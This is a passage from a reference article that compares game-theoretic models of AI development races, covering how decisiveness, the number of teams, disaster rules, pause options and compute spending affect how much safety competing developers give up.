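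Hirshleifer's contest has a similar difficulty. His equal players invest nothing until m times the value of the prize exceeds 4, and beyond that they have to choose their investments at random. Ewerhart and Sun find in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* that with many players and a fair amount of noise, at most one player invests anything. In the AI race, equal teams start to skimp on safety when m times e exceeds 2. This is half of Hirshleifer's threshold because skimping hurts a team only in the half of races that it wins. The teams then cut safety gradually, because each cut makes winning worth less.

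### How skimping saves time

The threshold also depends on the rule that equal cuts in safety multiply speed by the same factor. A patent race doesn't require this rule. Equal cuts in safety could instead add equal amounts to speed or subtract equal amounts from the time needed, and both alternatives are at least as plausible. The rule that subtracts time fits precautions that are a list of tests, each of which takes some weeks.

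The table compares the three rules for two equal teams with an enmity of 1 (calculations made for this reference). The second column gives the speed of a team with a safety level of 0.5, on a scale where a fully safe team has a speed of 1 and a reckless team has a speed of 2.

| As safety falls | Speed at safety 0.5 | Speed-up at which skimping starts, r = 1 | Safety level, r = 5 and b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
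| Speed rises by equal factors | 1.41 | 7.4 | 0.58 |
| Speed rises by equal amounts | 1.5 | 3 | 0.57 |
| Time falls by equal amounts | 1.33 | never | 0.67 |

With r = 1, the choice of rule matters a great deal. If precautions are a list of tests, no speed-up is large enough to make any team skimp on them. Skipping half the tests saves at most half the time, which raises a team's chance against a fully safe rival from 1/2 to 2/3 at best, but it also halves the value of winning. With r = 5, luck plays a smaller part and the three rules lead to similar results.

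Only the first rule makes the ratio race identical to the logistic race. Under the other two, a higher r still makes equal teams less careful once they skimp on safety at all.

### More than two teams

Both forms extend easily to n teams. If the teams are equal, each has a 1/n chance of winning, and the extra chance that a team gets per unit of safety given up is m(n − 1)/n². Putting these into the formula s = P/(eR) gives

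s = n / ((n − 1)me), up to the limit of 1.

With two teams, the safety level is 2/(me). It falls as more teams join, but never below 1/(me). In the 2013 model with no information, by contrast, the safety level is µ/(en), which falls towards zero as teams are added.

The table compares two races, both with an enmity of 1. In the first, the teams are equally capable and luck decides the winner, with m = 4. In the second, there is no luck, and the teams have capabilities between 0 and 1 that nobody knows. The gap is the average difference between the top two teams' scores, including luck (calculations made for this reference).

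| Teams | Safety, luck decides | Gap, luck decides | Safety, capability decides | Gap, capability decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The two races differ in how often the top two teams finish close together. Capability has an upper limit in the 2013 model, so among a hundred teams the best is barely ahead of the second best. Luck in the logistic race has no upper limit, so one team can be luckier than all the rest by a clear margin, and that margin hardly changes as the number of teams grows.

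Drugov and Ryvkin explain that a player has to beat the best of many rivals to win a large tournament, so the upper tail of the distribution of luck increasingly determines effort as players join. With performance on a logarithmic scale, the luck in Tullock's contest has a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail thins out at a steady rate. If luck were normally distributed, the tail would thin out faster, so the gap between the top two teams would slowly close as teams joined and safety would fall towards zero after all, though only with an enormous number of teams (calculation made for this reference).

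If m is at most 1/e, the lower limit on safety, 1/(me), is at or above full safety, so no number of equal rivals makes any team skimp. In a patent race with an enmity of 1, this holds as long as skimping speeds a team up by a factor of no more than about 2.7. If the factor is between 2.7 and 7.4, two equal teams take full precautions, but teams skimp once there are enough of them.

Real teams would differ in both luck and capability. If nobody knows the capabilities, the safety level is

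s = 1 / (em(1 − H)), up to the limit of 1,

where H is the average, over all possible capabilities, of the sum of the teams' squared chances of winning (calculation made for this reference). Economists use the same sum, with market shares in place of chances, to measure how concentrated an industry is. It is close to 1 if one team is nearly sure to win, and 1/n if all have the same chance.

A wide range of capabilities makes the race safer by raising H, but this effect disappears when there are many teams. The table shows the risk of disaster at m = 4 with an enmity of 1 (calculated for this reference; the figures for 50 teams are approximate).

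| µ | Two teams | 50 teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42% | 74% |
| 1 | 25% | 74% |
| 2 | 0% | 73% |

Raising µ from 0.5 to 2 removes all of the risk with two teams, but only about one percentage point with 50. With that many teams, several are always near the top of the capability range, however wide it is, and which of them wins depends on luck. The original finding still holds in the second column, but the effect is too small to matter. µ would have much effect again only if mµ were large compared with the number of teams, or if the distribution of capabilities had a long upper tail, so that one team could be far ahead of the others.

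## What if losing teams can cause the disaster too?

When losing teams can also cause a disaster, a wide range of capabilities still makes most races safer, but the benefit is smaller. It can disappear if one team is far behind and has nothing to lose, because its recklessness now endangers everyone.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's safety level matters. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, an earlier version of the paper by Emery-Xu and colleagues, calls this assumption extreme. Real races often involve a series of tests, any of which can go wrong. For example, in the space race, the United States failed to launch a satellite in December 1957 and succeeded two months later.

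### When both teams' safety counts

Emery-Xu and colleagues give the winner's safety level a weight of γ and the loser's a weight of 1 − γ:

overall safety = γ × winner's safety + (1 − γ) × loser's safety.

At γ = 1 the model is the same as the original, and at γ = 0.5 both teams matter equally. The analysis excludes lower values because a team that fails to build the technology is unlikely to add more risk than the team that builds it.

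With no information, their Proposition 6 gives each of two teams a safety level of

s = µ[γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e)] / (2e[F(µ) − F(0)]), up to the limit of 1.

As before, F(µ) − F(0) is 1 if there is no luck. Only the square bracket in the numerator is new, and it comes from what a team loses by cutting its safety. In the original race, a team that cut its safety by ε lost ε in the half of races that it won. Now it loses γε in the races it wins and (1 − γ)(1 − e)ε in the races it loses.

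Part of a team's care therefore benefits it only when its rival wins, and it values a rival's victory less than its own. With an enmity of 1, a rival's victory is worth nothing to it, so the bracket equals γ. If γ is 0.5, the loss from skimping on safety is half as large as before, while the gain from overtaking is the same, so the safety level halves. With µ = 1 and no luck, the safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 75%.

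Luck reduces the risk less than it did in the original race. At m = 2 with the same µ and enmity, the original race was perfectly safe, but with γ = 0.5 the risk is 42% (calculated for this reference).

*Information Hazards in AI Races* points out that a lower γ reduces the safety level by the same amount regardless of enmity. With µ = 1, γ = 0.5 and no luck, the safety level drops by 0.25, from 0.5 to 0.25 when enmity is 1 and from 1 to 0.75 when enmity is 0.5.

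The formula can fail when µ and enmity are both low (calculation made for this reference). Suppose both are 0.5, γ is 0.5 and there is no luck. The formula gives a safety level of 0.375, at which each team's expected payoff is 0.28. A team that switched to full precautions would always lose the race, but its expected payoff would rise to 0.34. Its precautions would make the rival's victory safer, so neither team would stay at 0.375.

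### Does a wider range of capabilities still help?

In the no-information formula, a higher µ still raises safety. The next table covers all three information cases with an enmity of 1 and no luck. Each cell shows the risk when only the winner matters, then the risk when both teams matter equally (calculations made for this reference).

| µ | No information | Private information | Public information |
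|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 75% | 67% → 83% | 67% → 83% |
| 2 | 0% → 50% | 33% → 67% | 42% → 71% |
| 4 | 0% → 0% | 8% → 38% | 23% → 61% |
| 10 | 0% → 0% | 1% → 15% | 10% → 55% |

Risk never rises with µ, but with private or public information it falls much more slowly than before.

With private information, one weak team is now enough to create danger even if its rival is strong, so the risk falls only as 1/µ instead of 1/µ². Each team also skimps more on safety. With γ = 0.5, it chooses a safety level equal to a third of its capability instead of half.

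With public information and an enmity of 1, the risk never falls below 50%, however large µ is. The leader takes full precautions once it is far enough ahead, but the runner-up drops all its precautions for even the tiniest chance of winning, because losing is as bad for it as a disaster. The runner-up's safety level counts for half of the total safety level.

This floor depends on enmity being exactly 1. If the runner-up benefits at all from the leader's safe victory and is far enough behind, it does best to take full precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly find that, with private information and enmity below 1, the weakest teams become more careful and moderately strong teams become the most dangerous. Those teams win more often, which raises the overall risk.

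Emery-Xu and colleagues solve the public race by simulation. With an enmity of 0.9, µ = 1.44 and m at 5 or 10, they find that risk rises in all three information cases as the loser's weight grows from 0 to 0.5. They compare the problem to air pollution, where countries have cut sulphur emissions far more than nitrogen oxide emissions since 1985. They think this is because a country keeps a larger share of the benefit when it cuts sulphur.

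### When the least careful team decides

With a weighted average, one team's care can still make up for another's neglect, which would be wrong if a single reckless AI were enough to cause a catastrophe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that because even responsible developers will disagree about what is safe, AI development may suffer from the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome.

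Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, builds a model on this rule. Every team finishes its own version of the technology and competes with it, even if another team has already succeeded. Each team chooses x, how loosely to restrict its technology. A higher x makes the technology stronger, but causes a catastrophe if it passes a critical level that nobody knows. The team with the highest x therefore determines the chance of a catastrophe.

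If there is no catastrophe, a ratio-form contest decides who wins the prize. Each team's chance of winning is proportional to x^α, where x is its performance and α sets how decisive the contest is. A catastrophe is worth −1 to everyone, losing safely is worth 0, and winning is worth π. On the original model's scale, this is an enmity of π/(1 + π), so a prize of 0.1 corresponds to an enmity of only about 0.09.

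All teams choose the same x in equilibrium. If one team were more restrictive than the loosest team, it could loosen its restrictions to that team's level and improve its chance of winning without adding any danger.

### The keenest team sets the standard

Suppose all teams have the same x and one of them considers going further. The extra danger is equally bad for every team, but the extra chance of winning is worth most to the team with the largest prize, π. If that team doesn't want to go further, no other team does. If it does, the others follow, because staying behind would lower their chances of winning without making them any safer. Polborn concludes that only the preferences of the team with the largest prize determine which levels of x can be equilibria.

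Polborn illustrates π with Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project. Compton recalled thinking it was better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind, which corresponds to a π of 0. He later agreed to go ahead if the risk was below about three in a million.

A cautious team like this does not make the race safer. Suppose there are two teams and α is 30. If one team has a π of 0.1 and the other has 0.001, the risk is 41.7%, the same as if both had 0.1. If both had 0.001, the risk would be 0.7% (calculated for this reference).

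Polborn also considers a version in which a higher x costs money. A team with a much smaller prize may then stay behind the others.

### How much risk the teams accept

In Polborn's worked example, the chance of a catastrophe, p, rises in proportion to x, up to a maximum. Suppose all n teams accept the same p, and then one team raises its own p by a small amount ε.

- The team's chance of winning rises by (ε/p) × α(n − 1)/n². This is worth π if there is no catastrophe, so the team gains (1 − p)π times that amount.
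- The team loses ε × (1 + π/n), because a catastrophe costs it 1 and also its expected prize.

These are equal when

p/(1 − p) = απ(n − 1) / (n(n + π)).

This rearranges Polborn's formula. With two teams, a prize of 0.1 and α = 3, the right side is 0.3/4.2, or 1/14, so p is 1/15, or 6.7%. Raising α to 30 raises p to 41.7%.

If the formula gives a p above the maximum, the only equilibrium is for every team to be as reckless as possible. With two teams and a prize of 0.1, this happens when α exceeds 10.5 if the maximum risk is 20%, or 42 if it is 50% (calculations made for this reference). A smaller prize raises this threshold, but Polborn proves that one exists for any positive prize, even one that is tiny compared with the loss, so a more decisive contest is more dangerous here too.

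The formula is based only on whether a team gains from a tiny increase in risk. With more than two teams, a team can gain from a larger increase even when it wouldn't gain from a tiny one. For example, with five teams, a prize of 0.1 and α = 30, the formula gives a risk of 32%. But if one of those teams raised x by 9%, its chance of winning would rise from 20% to 77%, while the risk would rise only to 35%. The team would gain from this change, so 32% is not an equilibrium.

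Polborn's Proposition 2 gives the full condition, which rules out jumps of any size. The table compares the two conditions for a prize of 0.1. The full-condition figures and the row for ten teams were calculated for this reference.

| Teams | α = 3, formula | α = 3, full condition | α = 30, formula | α = 30, full condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 4.7% | 32% | 38% |
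| 10 | 2.6% | 3.4% | 21% | 34% |

These are the lowest risks at which the teams can settle. In this example, every higher risk, up to and including maximal recklessness, is also an equilibrium, because no team can make the world safer by being careful alone. Polborn follows Hirshleifer's argument that the best equilibrium is the natural one to coordinate on, and notes that the teams would reach it if they moved one after another. Teams that choose in secret or start from a careless position may not reach it.

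### Why two teams are the worst case

In the table, two teams are more dangerous than five or ten, the opposite of the original model's result with no information or public information. The results differ because adding teams has a different effect under each rule on how much a team loses by skimping on safety.

When only the winner's safety matters, a team with more rivals wins less often and so has less to lose by skimping on safety. When the least careful team determines the risk of disaster, a team's carelessness can kill it whether it wins or loses, so most of the danger from skimping remains however many rivals it has. But as the number of rivals grows, a small increase in x becomes less likely to decide who wins.

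In the logistic race with m = 10 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two equal teams to ten raises the risk of disaster from 60% to 78% if only the winner can cause one. If the risk instead depends on the least careful team, it falls from 40% to 18% in the safest equilibrium (calculations made for this reference).

Polborn proves the result only for a prize of at most 1, which corresponds to an enmity of at most 0.5. Above that, a team cares mainly about winning, and three teams can be more dangerous than two. With an enmity of 1, a team gets nothing from the races it loses, so if the teams are equal, the two rules give it the same incentives.

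In other models where everyone shares the catastrophe, more competitors add risk. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each lab adds to the total danger, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake. The risk is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. With three labs, it falls to 49% if the contest is half as decisive and rises to 81% if it is twice as decisive. The 75% is an assumption taken from a scenario, so these figures show the direction of the effect, not its real size. In this model, winning is worth four times as much as losing safely, which corresponds to an enmity of 0.75, above the limit in Polborn's proof.

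Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more firms mean more danger. Their firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and a more fragmented industry puts more of the total into speed. With enough firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work, this is because a catastrophe would hurt a firm even if it had left the race.

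### When one team is ahead

Polborn's teams differ in how much they want to win but not in fixed capability, so his model can't test the original finding on its own. The logistic race can test it if only the disaster rule changes. The table gives the risk for two teams that know the gap between them, with m = 10 and an enmity of 1. The figures were calculated for this reference, and the last column is for the safest equilibrium.

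| Gap | Only the winner matters | Both matter equally | The least careful team decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 76% | 90% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 80% | 90% |
| 1 | 18% | 60% | 90% |

In the last column, a bigger gap makes the race more dangerous. As before, the runner-up skimps heavily on safety because it will probably lose anyway. The leader can't make the race safer by being more careful than the runner-up, so it skimps just as much.

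Slightly less enmity reverses this. With an enmity of 0.9 and a gap of 1, both teams can take full precautions when the least careful team determines the risk, because the runner-up would rather lose safely than risk disaster for a tiny chance of winning. Teams A and B from the earlier example, with a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, have a risk of about 1% at m = 10 in their safest equilibrium, compared with 41% when only the winner's precautions matter. The risk is lower because each team would suffer from its own carelessness even if it lost.

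## What if the only choice is to race or to pause?

Two states that can only race or pause may both pause out of self-interest, if a disaster would harm them enough. The more the race depends on luck, the less harmful the disaster needs to be.

Roussel and colleagues reach this result in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They respond to critics who see a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other side does. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, their plain-language account, they claim only that the conditions for a pause can exist. They call whether those conditions exist now "a separate question".

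In the model, pausing means a safety level of 1 and racing means 0.85, so a racing state that wins has an assumed 15% chance of causing a disaster. As in the original model, only the winner can cause a disaster. The chance of winning follows the same logistic function as before, with σ as the amount of luck. Since σ is the inverse of decisiveness (m), σ = 0.1 means m = 10.

Each state receives one of three payoffs:

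- 1 if it wins safely;
- 1 − W if its rival wins safely, where W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1;
- −C if there is a disaster.

### When it pays to pause

Let P be a state's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, so its rival's chance is 1 − P. A state that races against a pausing rival gains 0.15 in score, which multiplies its odds of winning by k = exp(0.15/σ).

Suppose first that the rival pauses. Racing raises the state's chance of winning from P to some higher chance, R, and the extra victories are worth (R − P)W. But all its victories now carry a 15% risk of turning a payoff of 1 into −C, which costs R × 0.15 × (1 + C). Pausing is better when this cost is at least as large as the gain, and that simplifies to

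C ≥ W(1 − P)(1 − 1/k)/0.15 − 1.

Now suppose that the rival races. If the state pauses, its chance falls from P to some lower chance, L. In the races it still wins, its AI is now safe, which is worth L × 0.15 × (1 + C). In the races that it throws away by pausing, the risk of disaster is 15% whichever state wins. It loses W only in the other 85% of them, so the price of pausing is (P − L) × 0.85W. Pausing alone is better when

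C ≥ W(1 − P) × 0.85(k − 1)/0.15 − 1.

The table applies both conditions to equal states in a winner-takes-all race, where W is 1 and P is 50% (calculations made for this reference). The last two columns give the smallest C at which a state pauses, so 1.6 means that a state pauses only if a disaster is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good.

| σ | Racer's chance against a pausing rival | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
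|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 2.2 | 53 |
| 0.1 | 82% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.2 | 68% | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 0 | 0 |

Luck lowers the cost needed for a pause, just as it makes teams more careful in the models where safety can take any value. The effect is largest for a state whose rival is already racing. As luck disappears, the cost needed for a joint pause rises only to 2.3, but the cost needed for a state to pause alone rises without limit, because that state is then certain to lose.

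### Four outcomes

At σ = 0.1, two equal states will each race whatever the other does if C is below 1.6. Both would be better off if both paused, so the critics are right about this case. If C is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, each state wants to do what the other does, so they face a coordination problem in which both pausing and both racing are equilibria.

The fourth outcome, in which only the leader pauses, can occur only when one state is ahead. Both thresholds are proportional to the rival's chance of winning (apart from the final −1), so the leader is always more willing to pause than the runner-up. The next table gives the values of C that lead to each outcome when σ is 0.1 and W is 1 (calculated for this reference).

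| Gap in capability | Both race | Both pause or both race | Only the leader pauses | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |
| 0.3 | never | never | below 3.9 | above 3.9 |

The leader starts to pause on its own once the gap is close to 0.15, the amount a state can gain by racing. With a gap of 0.3, the leader stays ahead even if the runner-up races, and it pauses no matter how small C is. The runner-up then wins only 18% of the time, so the risk of disaster is about 3%.

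A small gap can raise the risk, though. If C is 2, equal states can keep a joint pause. With a gap of 0.1, the runner-up breaks the pause, the leader follows, and the risk is 15%. With a gap of 0.2, only the runner-up races, and the risk is about 6%. So the original finding, that a wider range of capabilities makes the race safer, holds here if equal states would have failed to coordinate on a pause. If they would have succeeded, a small gap raises the risk, and widening it further then lowers the risk.

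Other simple models have the same middle region, where racing and pausing are both stable. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma for this reason. The players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) are more willing to gamble. If they can only be always safe or always unsafe, both players are unsafe when carelessness has less than about a 52% chance of making a player lose everything. Between about 52% and 92%, it is stable for both to be safe or for both to be unsafe, and above that only safe play is stable.

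### Is the cost of disaster a new ingredient?

The 2013 model already covers the case where C is greater than 1, meaning that a disaster does more harm than a victory does good (calculation made for this reference). Roussel and colleagues say that they depart from the 2013 model by allowing this case. The 2013 model's payoff of 0 for a disaster is only a choice of scale, which Armstrong and colleagues make when they "renormalise" the teams' utilities. Adding the same amount to every payoff, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes which option a player prefers.

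If C is added to each payoff in the newer model and the results are divided by 1 + C, a safe victory is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0 and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − W/(1 + C). These are the payoffs of the original model with an enmity of

e = W/(1 + C).

In a winner-takes-all race, a C of 1 therefore corresponds to an enmity of 0.5, one of the two values for which Armstrong and colleagues plotted their results. A C of 9 corresponds to an enmity of 0.1, at which a team already considers a disaster ten times as far below victory as defeat is.

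The formula is still useful because it separates two reasons for low enmity. Trust between governments lowers W, and fear of disaster raises C. A government that becomes more afraid of its own AI behaves exactly as if it had become friendlier to its rival.

### Small cuts in safety

The main difference from the 2013 model is that the states have only two options, which makes a pause look more stable than it is. At σ = 0.1 and C = 2, two equal states can both pause because neither gains by cutting safety from 1 to 0.85. But a state would gain by cutting it to 0.95, which raises its chance of winning from 50% to 62% and adds only a 5% risk. C would have to be 2.9 for a pause to survive this smaller cut, and at least 4 to rule out cuts of every size (calculations made for this reference).

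If the states could choose any safety level, the same values would give an enmity of 1/3 and a decisiveness of 10. The formula for equal teams, s = 2/(em), then gives a safety level of 0.6 and a 40% risk of disaster. With two options, the risk is either zero or 15%. It is lower partly because no state in the model can choose a safety level below 0.85. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a third option as a possible extension, where a state keeps developing but puts more into safety. They expect this option to be rational only in very specific circumstances, but the calculation above suggests that it could undermine a joint pause over a fairly wide range.

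The 15% figure itself also matters because it determines both how dangerous racing is and how much speed it adds. The table shows results for equal states at σ = 0.1 in a winner-takes-all race, calculated for this reference.

| Risk if a racing state wins | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 21 |

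More dangerous racing makes a joint pause easier to keep but a lone pause harder to justify, because a state that pauses alone falls further behind. This complicates the evidence from opinion polls that Roussel and colleagues cite for a growing willingness to pause. In one of them, a 2023 YouGov poll, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. Such a poll can't separate people who think a disaster is likely from people who think it would be very bad. In the model, believing that a disaster would be very bad always favours pausing, but believing that one is likely can push a state to race if its rival already does.

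### Luck, or doubt that superintelligence is possible?

Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, and they conclude that some of this uncertainty helps cooperation. In their formula, however, σ represents uncertainty about which state wins. The two states' chances of winning always add up to 100%, so one of them always builds superintelligence. A higher σ brings their chances closer together, lowering the leader's chance and raising the runner-up's by the same amount.

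Doubt about whether anyone can win would not change either state's choice if both states would get the same payoff, whatever they chose, when superintelligence is impossible. If superintelligence is possible with probability q, each difference in expected payoff between racing and pausing is multiplied by q, so the better choice stays the same. At σ = 0.1, equal states would still need a C of 1.6 or 8.9, whether q was 100% or 10% (calculation made for this reference).

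Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible would matter only if racing or pausing had costs. If racing is expensive, doubt favours pausing. If pausing means giving up profits from ordinary AI products, doubt favours racing, since pausing would sacrifice certain profits to avoid an uncertain danger. So this model gives a government that thinks superintelligence may be a fantasy no clear reason to accept a moratorium.

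### What counts as a pause

In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states that both pause still compete, and one of them safely gains the winner's advantage. Their moratorium is therefore a race with full precautions, and the model has no payoff for a world in which nobody builds superintelligence.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post from August 2026, does have one. If neither side builds, nothing happens and both get 0. A side that builds alone is certain to arrive first, and it gains W if its AI is safe and loses D if it isn't (W here is what winning is worth compared with nobody building, and D is the size of the loss from a disaster). With a chance q of disaster, breaking a mutual pause is a bad idea if

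q > W/(W + D).

If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk of disaster is enough to deter a side from breaking the pause. Neither luck nor the size of a loser's loss affects this condition, because a side that breaks the pause has nobody to race against. This assumption reasonably fits a halt that a rival can't quickly reverse. If the rival could notice and restart, the breaker would be in a race and luck would matter again.

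Once one side builds, the other does better by building too, because staying out leaves the risk of disaster unchanged and guarantees defeat. The post's author adds in a comment that this can change if the losing side's AI could also cause a disaster, because staying out would then reduce the danger.

D is also debatable. One commenter suggested that winning might be worth a great deal to an individual decision-maker, since superintelligence could let them live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. The author thought few people in government reason this way, though the heads of AI companies might.

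Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, do keep luck in the choice. Their two countries develop AI at a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to arrive gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, whoever wins. A baseline country has a chance x, below 50%, of beating an accelerating one. Accelerating against a baseline rival therefore pays only if

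(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

More luck again makes restraint easier. At σ = 0.1, a pausing state's chance, x, is 18%, and the countries can stay at the baseline pace if c is more than 32% of the difference between A and B. At σ = 0.2, x is 32%, and c need only be more than 18% of that difference (calculations made for this reference).

In the RAND model, no country holds back alone, however large the harm c from a disaster, because once its rival accelerates, it suffers that harm anyway. In Roussel and colleagues' model, pausing alone does reduce the risk, because the pausing state might win. So if the disaster doesn't depend on who wins, there is no outcome in which only the leader pauses, and the game is either a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination problem.

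In all these models, a state chooses once and can't respond if its rival breaks the pause. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms stop and restart at any time, and the danger depends on how far the leading firm's capabilities exceed what safety research can handle. They find the same three regions as the danger rises. At first only racing is stable, then both racing and pausing are, and then only pausing is. Their pause is a real halt that lets safety research catch up, but a firm already past the safe level stays in danger until that happens.

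## What if teams can buy capability or race over several years?

If teams can buy capability, a more decisive race makes them spend more, and most of the extra money goes to speed. In a race over several years, the danger depends on how long a lead lasts and whether a trailing team can overtake. A long lead can then make the leader less careful, the opposite of the original finding.

### Buying speed and safety

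A team that is behind in the 2013 model can only skimp. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let teams buy computing power (compute) and divide it between performance and safety. Their two formulas are

performance = B × (compute for speed)^β

odds of a safe AI = A × (compute for safety)^α / performance^θ.

The odds of a safe AI are the chance that it is safe divided by the chance that it isn't. A and B measure how good a team is at producing safety and performance, respectively. θ measures the tradeoff between safety and performance, which Trager and other co-authors had studied in 2021. If θ is positive, a stronger system is harder to make safe. θ can be negative, for example if customers only buy self-driving cars that are both good and safe.

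A team's chance of winning is its share of total performance, which is the ratio rule with r = 1. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0 and a disaster is worth −d, so enmity is 1/(1 + d) on the original scale. Every team pays for its compute, even if it loses.

### Where the extra money goes

Jensen and colleagues don't vary decisiveness, but their model allows it if performance is raised to a power r before the teams' shares are compared. For two equal teams, when only the winner can cause a disaster, the equilibrium spending of each team is then

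spending on safety = α(1 + d)s(1 − s)/2

spending on speed = βs[r/4 − θ(1 + d)(1 − s)/2],

where s is the safety level (derivation made for this reference). Decisiveness appears only in the second formula. A higher r makes performance more valuable, so teams buy more of it. It affects spending on safety only indirectly, by changing how safe the teams are.

The table shows an example, calculated for this reference, with α = β = 0.5, θ = B = d = 1 and A = 10. Spending is a percentage of the value of winning.

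| r | Spending on speed | Spending on safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5% | 4.7% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 6.0% | 13.9% |
| 3 | 24.7% | 6.7% | 16.1% |

Each team spends about 20 percentage points more at r = 3 than at r = 1, and about 18 of those points go to speed. Teams also spend slightly more on safety because their stronger systems are more dangerous, but not enough to offset the added danger. The extra speed doesn't help either team win, since both buy the same amount.

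The result depends on θ, which measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves. If θ is zero, a more decisive race wastes money without making anyone less safe. If θ is slightly negative, the extra performance makes the race safer. Spending on speed is therefore dangerous only when stronger systems are harder to make safe, whereas in the 2013 model going faster always means taking fewer precautions.

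Decisiveness also has an upper limit here. At r = 4 in this example, each team spends so much that it would do just as well by dropping out.

### Cheaper compute and subsidies

Jensen and colleagues find that raising the price of compute for everybody makes identical teams safer if and only if θ > α/β. To see why, suppose both teams double all their compute, which multiplies the odds of a safe AI by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, this factor is 1.19 when θ is 0.5, so more compute makes AI safer. When θ is 2, the factor is 0.71, so more compute makes AI more dangerous.

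Subsidising only one team has a similar effect to widening the gap in capability. If the subsidy is large enough, the other team can no longer compete, and the subsidised team can spend its cheap compute on safety, which can make the risk arbitrarily low. A smaller subsidy, however, can raise the risk. Jensen and colleagues warn that the result for large subsidies assumes that performance is useful only for winning. A team that valued a stronger AI for its own sake might keep spending on speed after its rival had given up.

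Subsidising the bolder team is sometimes safer than subsidising the more careful one. Suppose one team thinks a disaster would be twice as bad as its rival does. A subsidy for this team pushes the bolder rival to cut safety to keep up. If the bolder team gets the subsidy instead, it feels less pressure, and the cautious team doesn't give up much safety to catch it. In one of the paper's examples, where each team can cause a disaster on its own, subsidising the bolder team is safer at every plotted value of θ.

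These claims rest on computer solutions for many combinations of parameters, not on proofs.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study budgets instead of prices. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner on average, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses once there are so many firms that they race against their own interest. Because the firms' budgets are fixed, the model can't show whether a more decisive race would attract more money.

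### The value of a month's head start

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each lab chooses a fixed share of its compute to devote to research on stronger AI. Labs arrive at different times, and a logistic function turns their arrival dates into chances of winning a commercial prize. The function's decisiveness parameter, κ, is 0.075 per month in the main scenario, so a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

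Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the total danger by at least

n × discount rate + κ(n − 1) × prize share,

where n is the number of labs and the prize share is the part of the industry's final value that goes to the winner. The danger here is the hazard added up over the whole period. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month and a prize share of a half, a month must remove about 8.3% (0.75% from the first term and 7.5% from the contest). A single rule for all the labs would accept the delay for just 0.25%, because the labs gain nothing as a group from beating each other.

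| Decisiveness | Compute used for research | Time to finish | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Half | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Main scenario | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Double | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Because the labs are equally capable, a more decisive contest can't favour the most capable one and only rewards haste. The risk changes little in the last step because the labs are already putting half their compute into research and can't put in more than 95%.

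The model assumes that the remaining 5% always goes to safety, so any extra compute for research comes from serving customers. The model therefore can't show whether a more decisive race reduces safety spending. The labs in the model earn nothing from customers during the race, so if they could choose, they would move the compute used to serve customers into safety.

The paper tests higher safety shares. If every lab has to spend 25% on safety, racing labs raise their research from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only from 75% to 54%. Better safety research has a similar effect. If each month of it produces 25% more knowledge, the risk would fall to 63% at the original speed, but the labs speed up and the risk ends at 66%.

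Rather than measuring κ, the paper sets it so that racing labs spend half their compute on research, as in its starting scenario. If the prize were larger or smaller, κ would have to be different for labs to choose the same speed.

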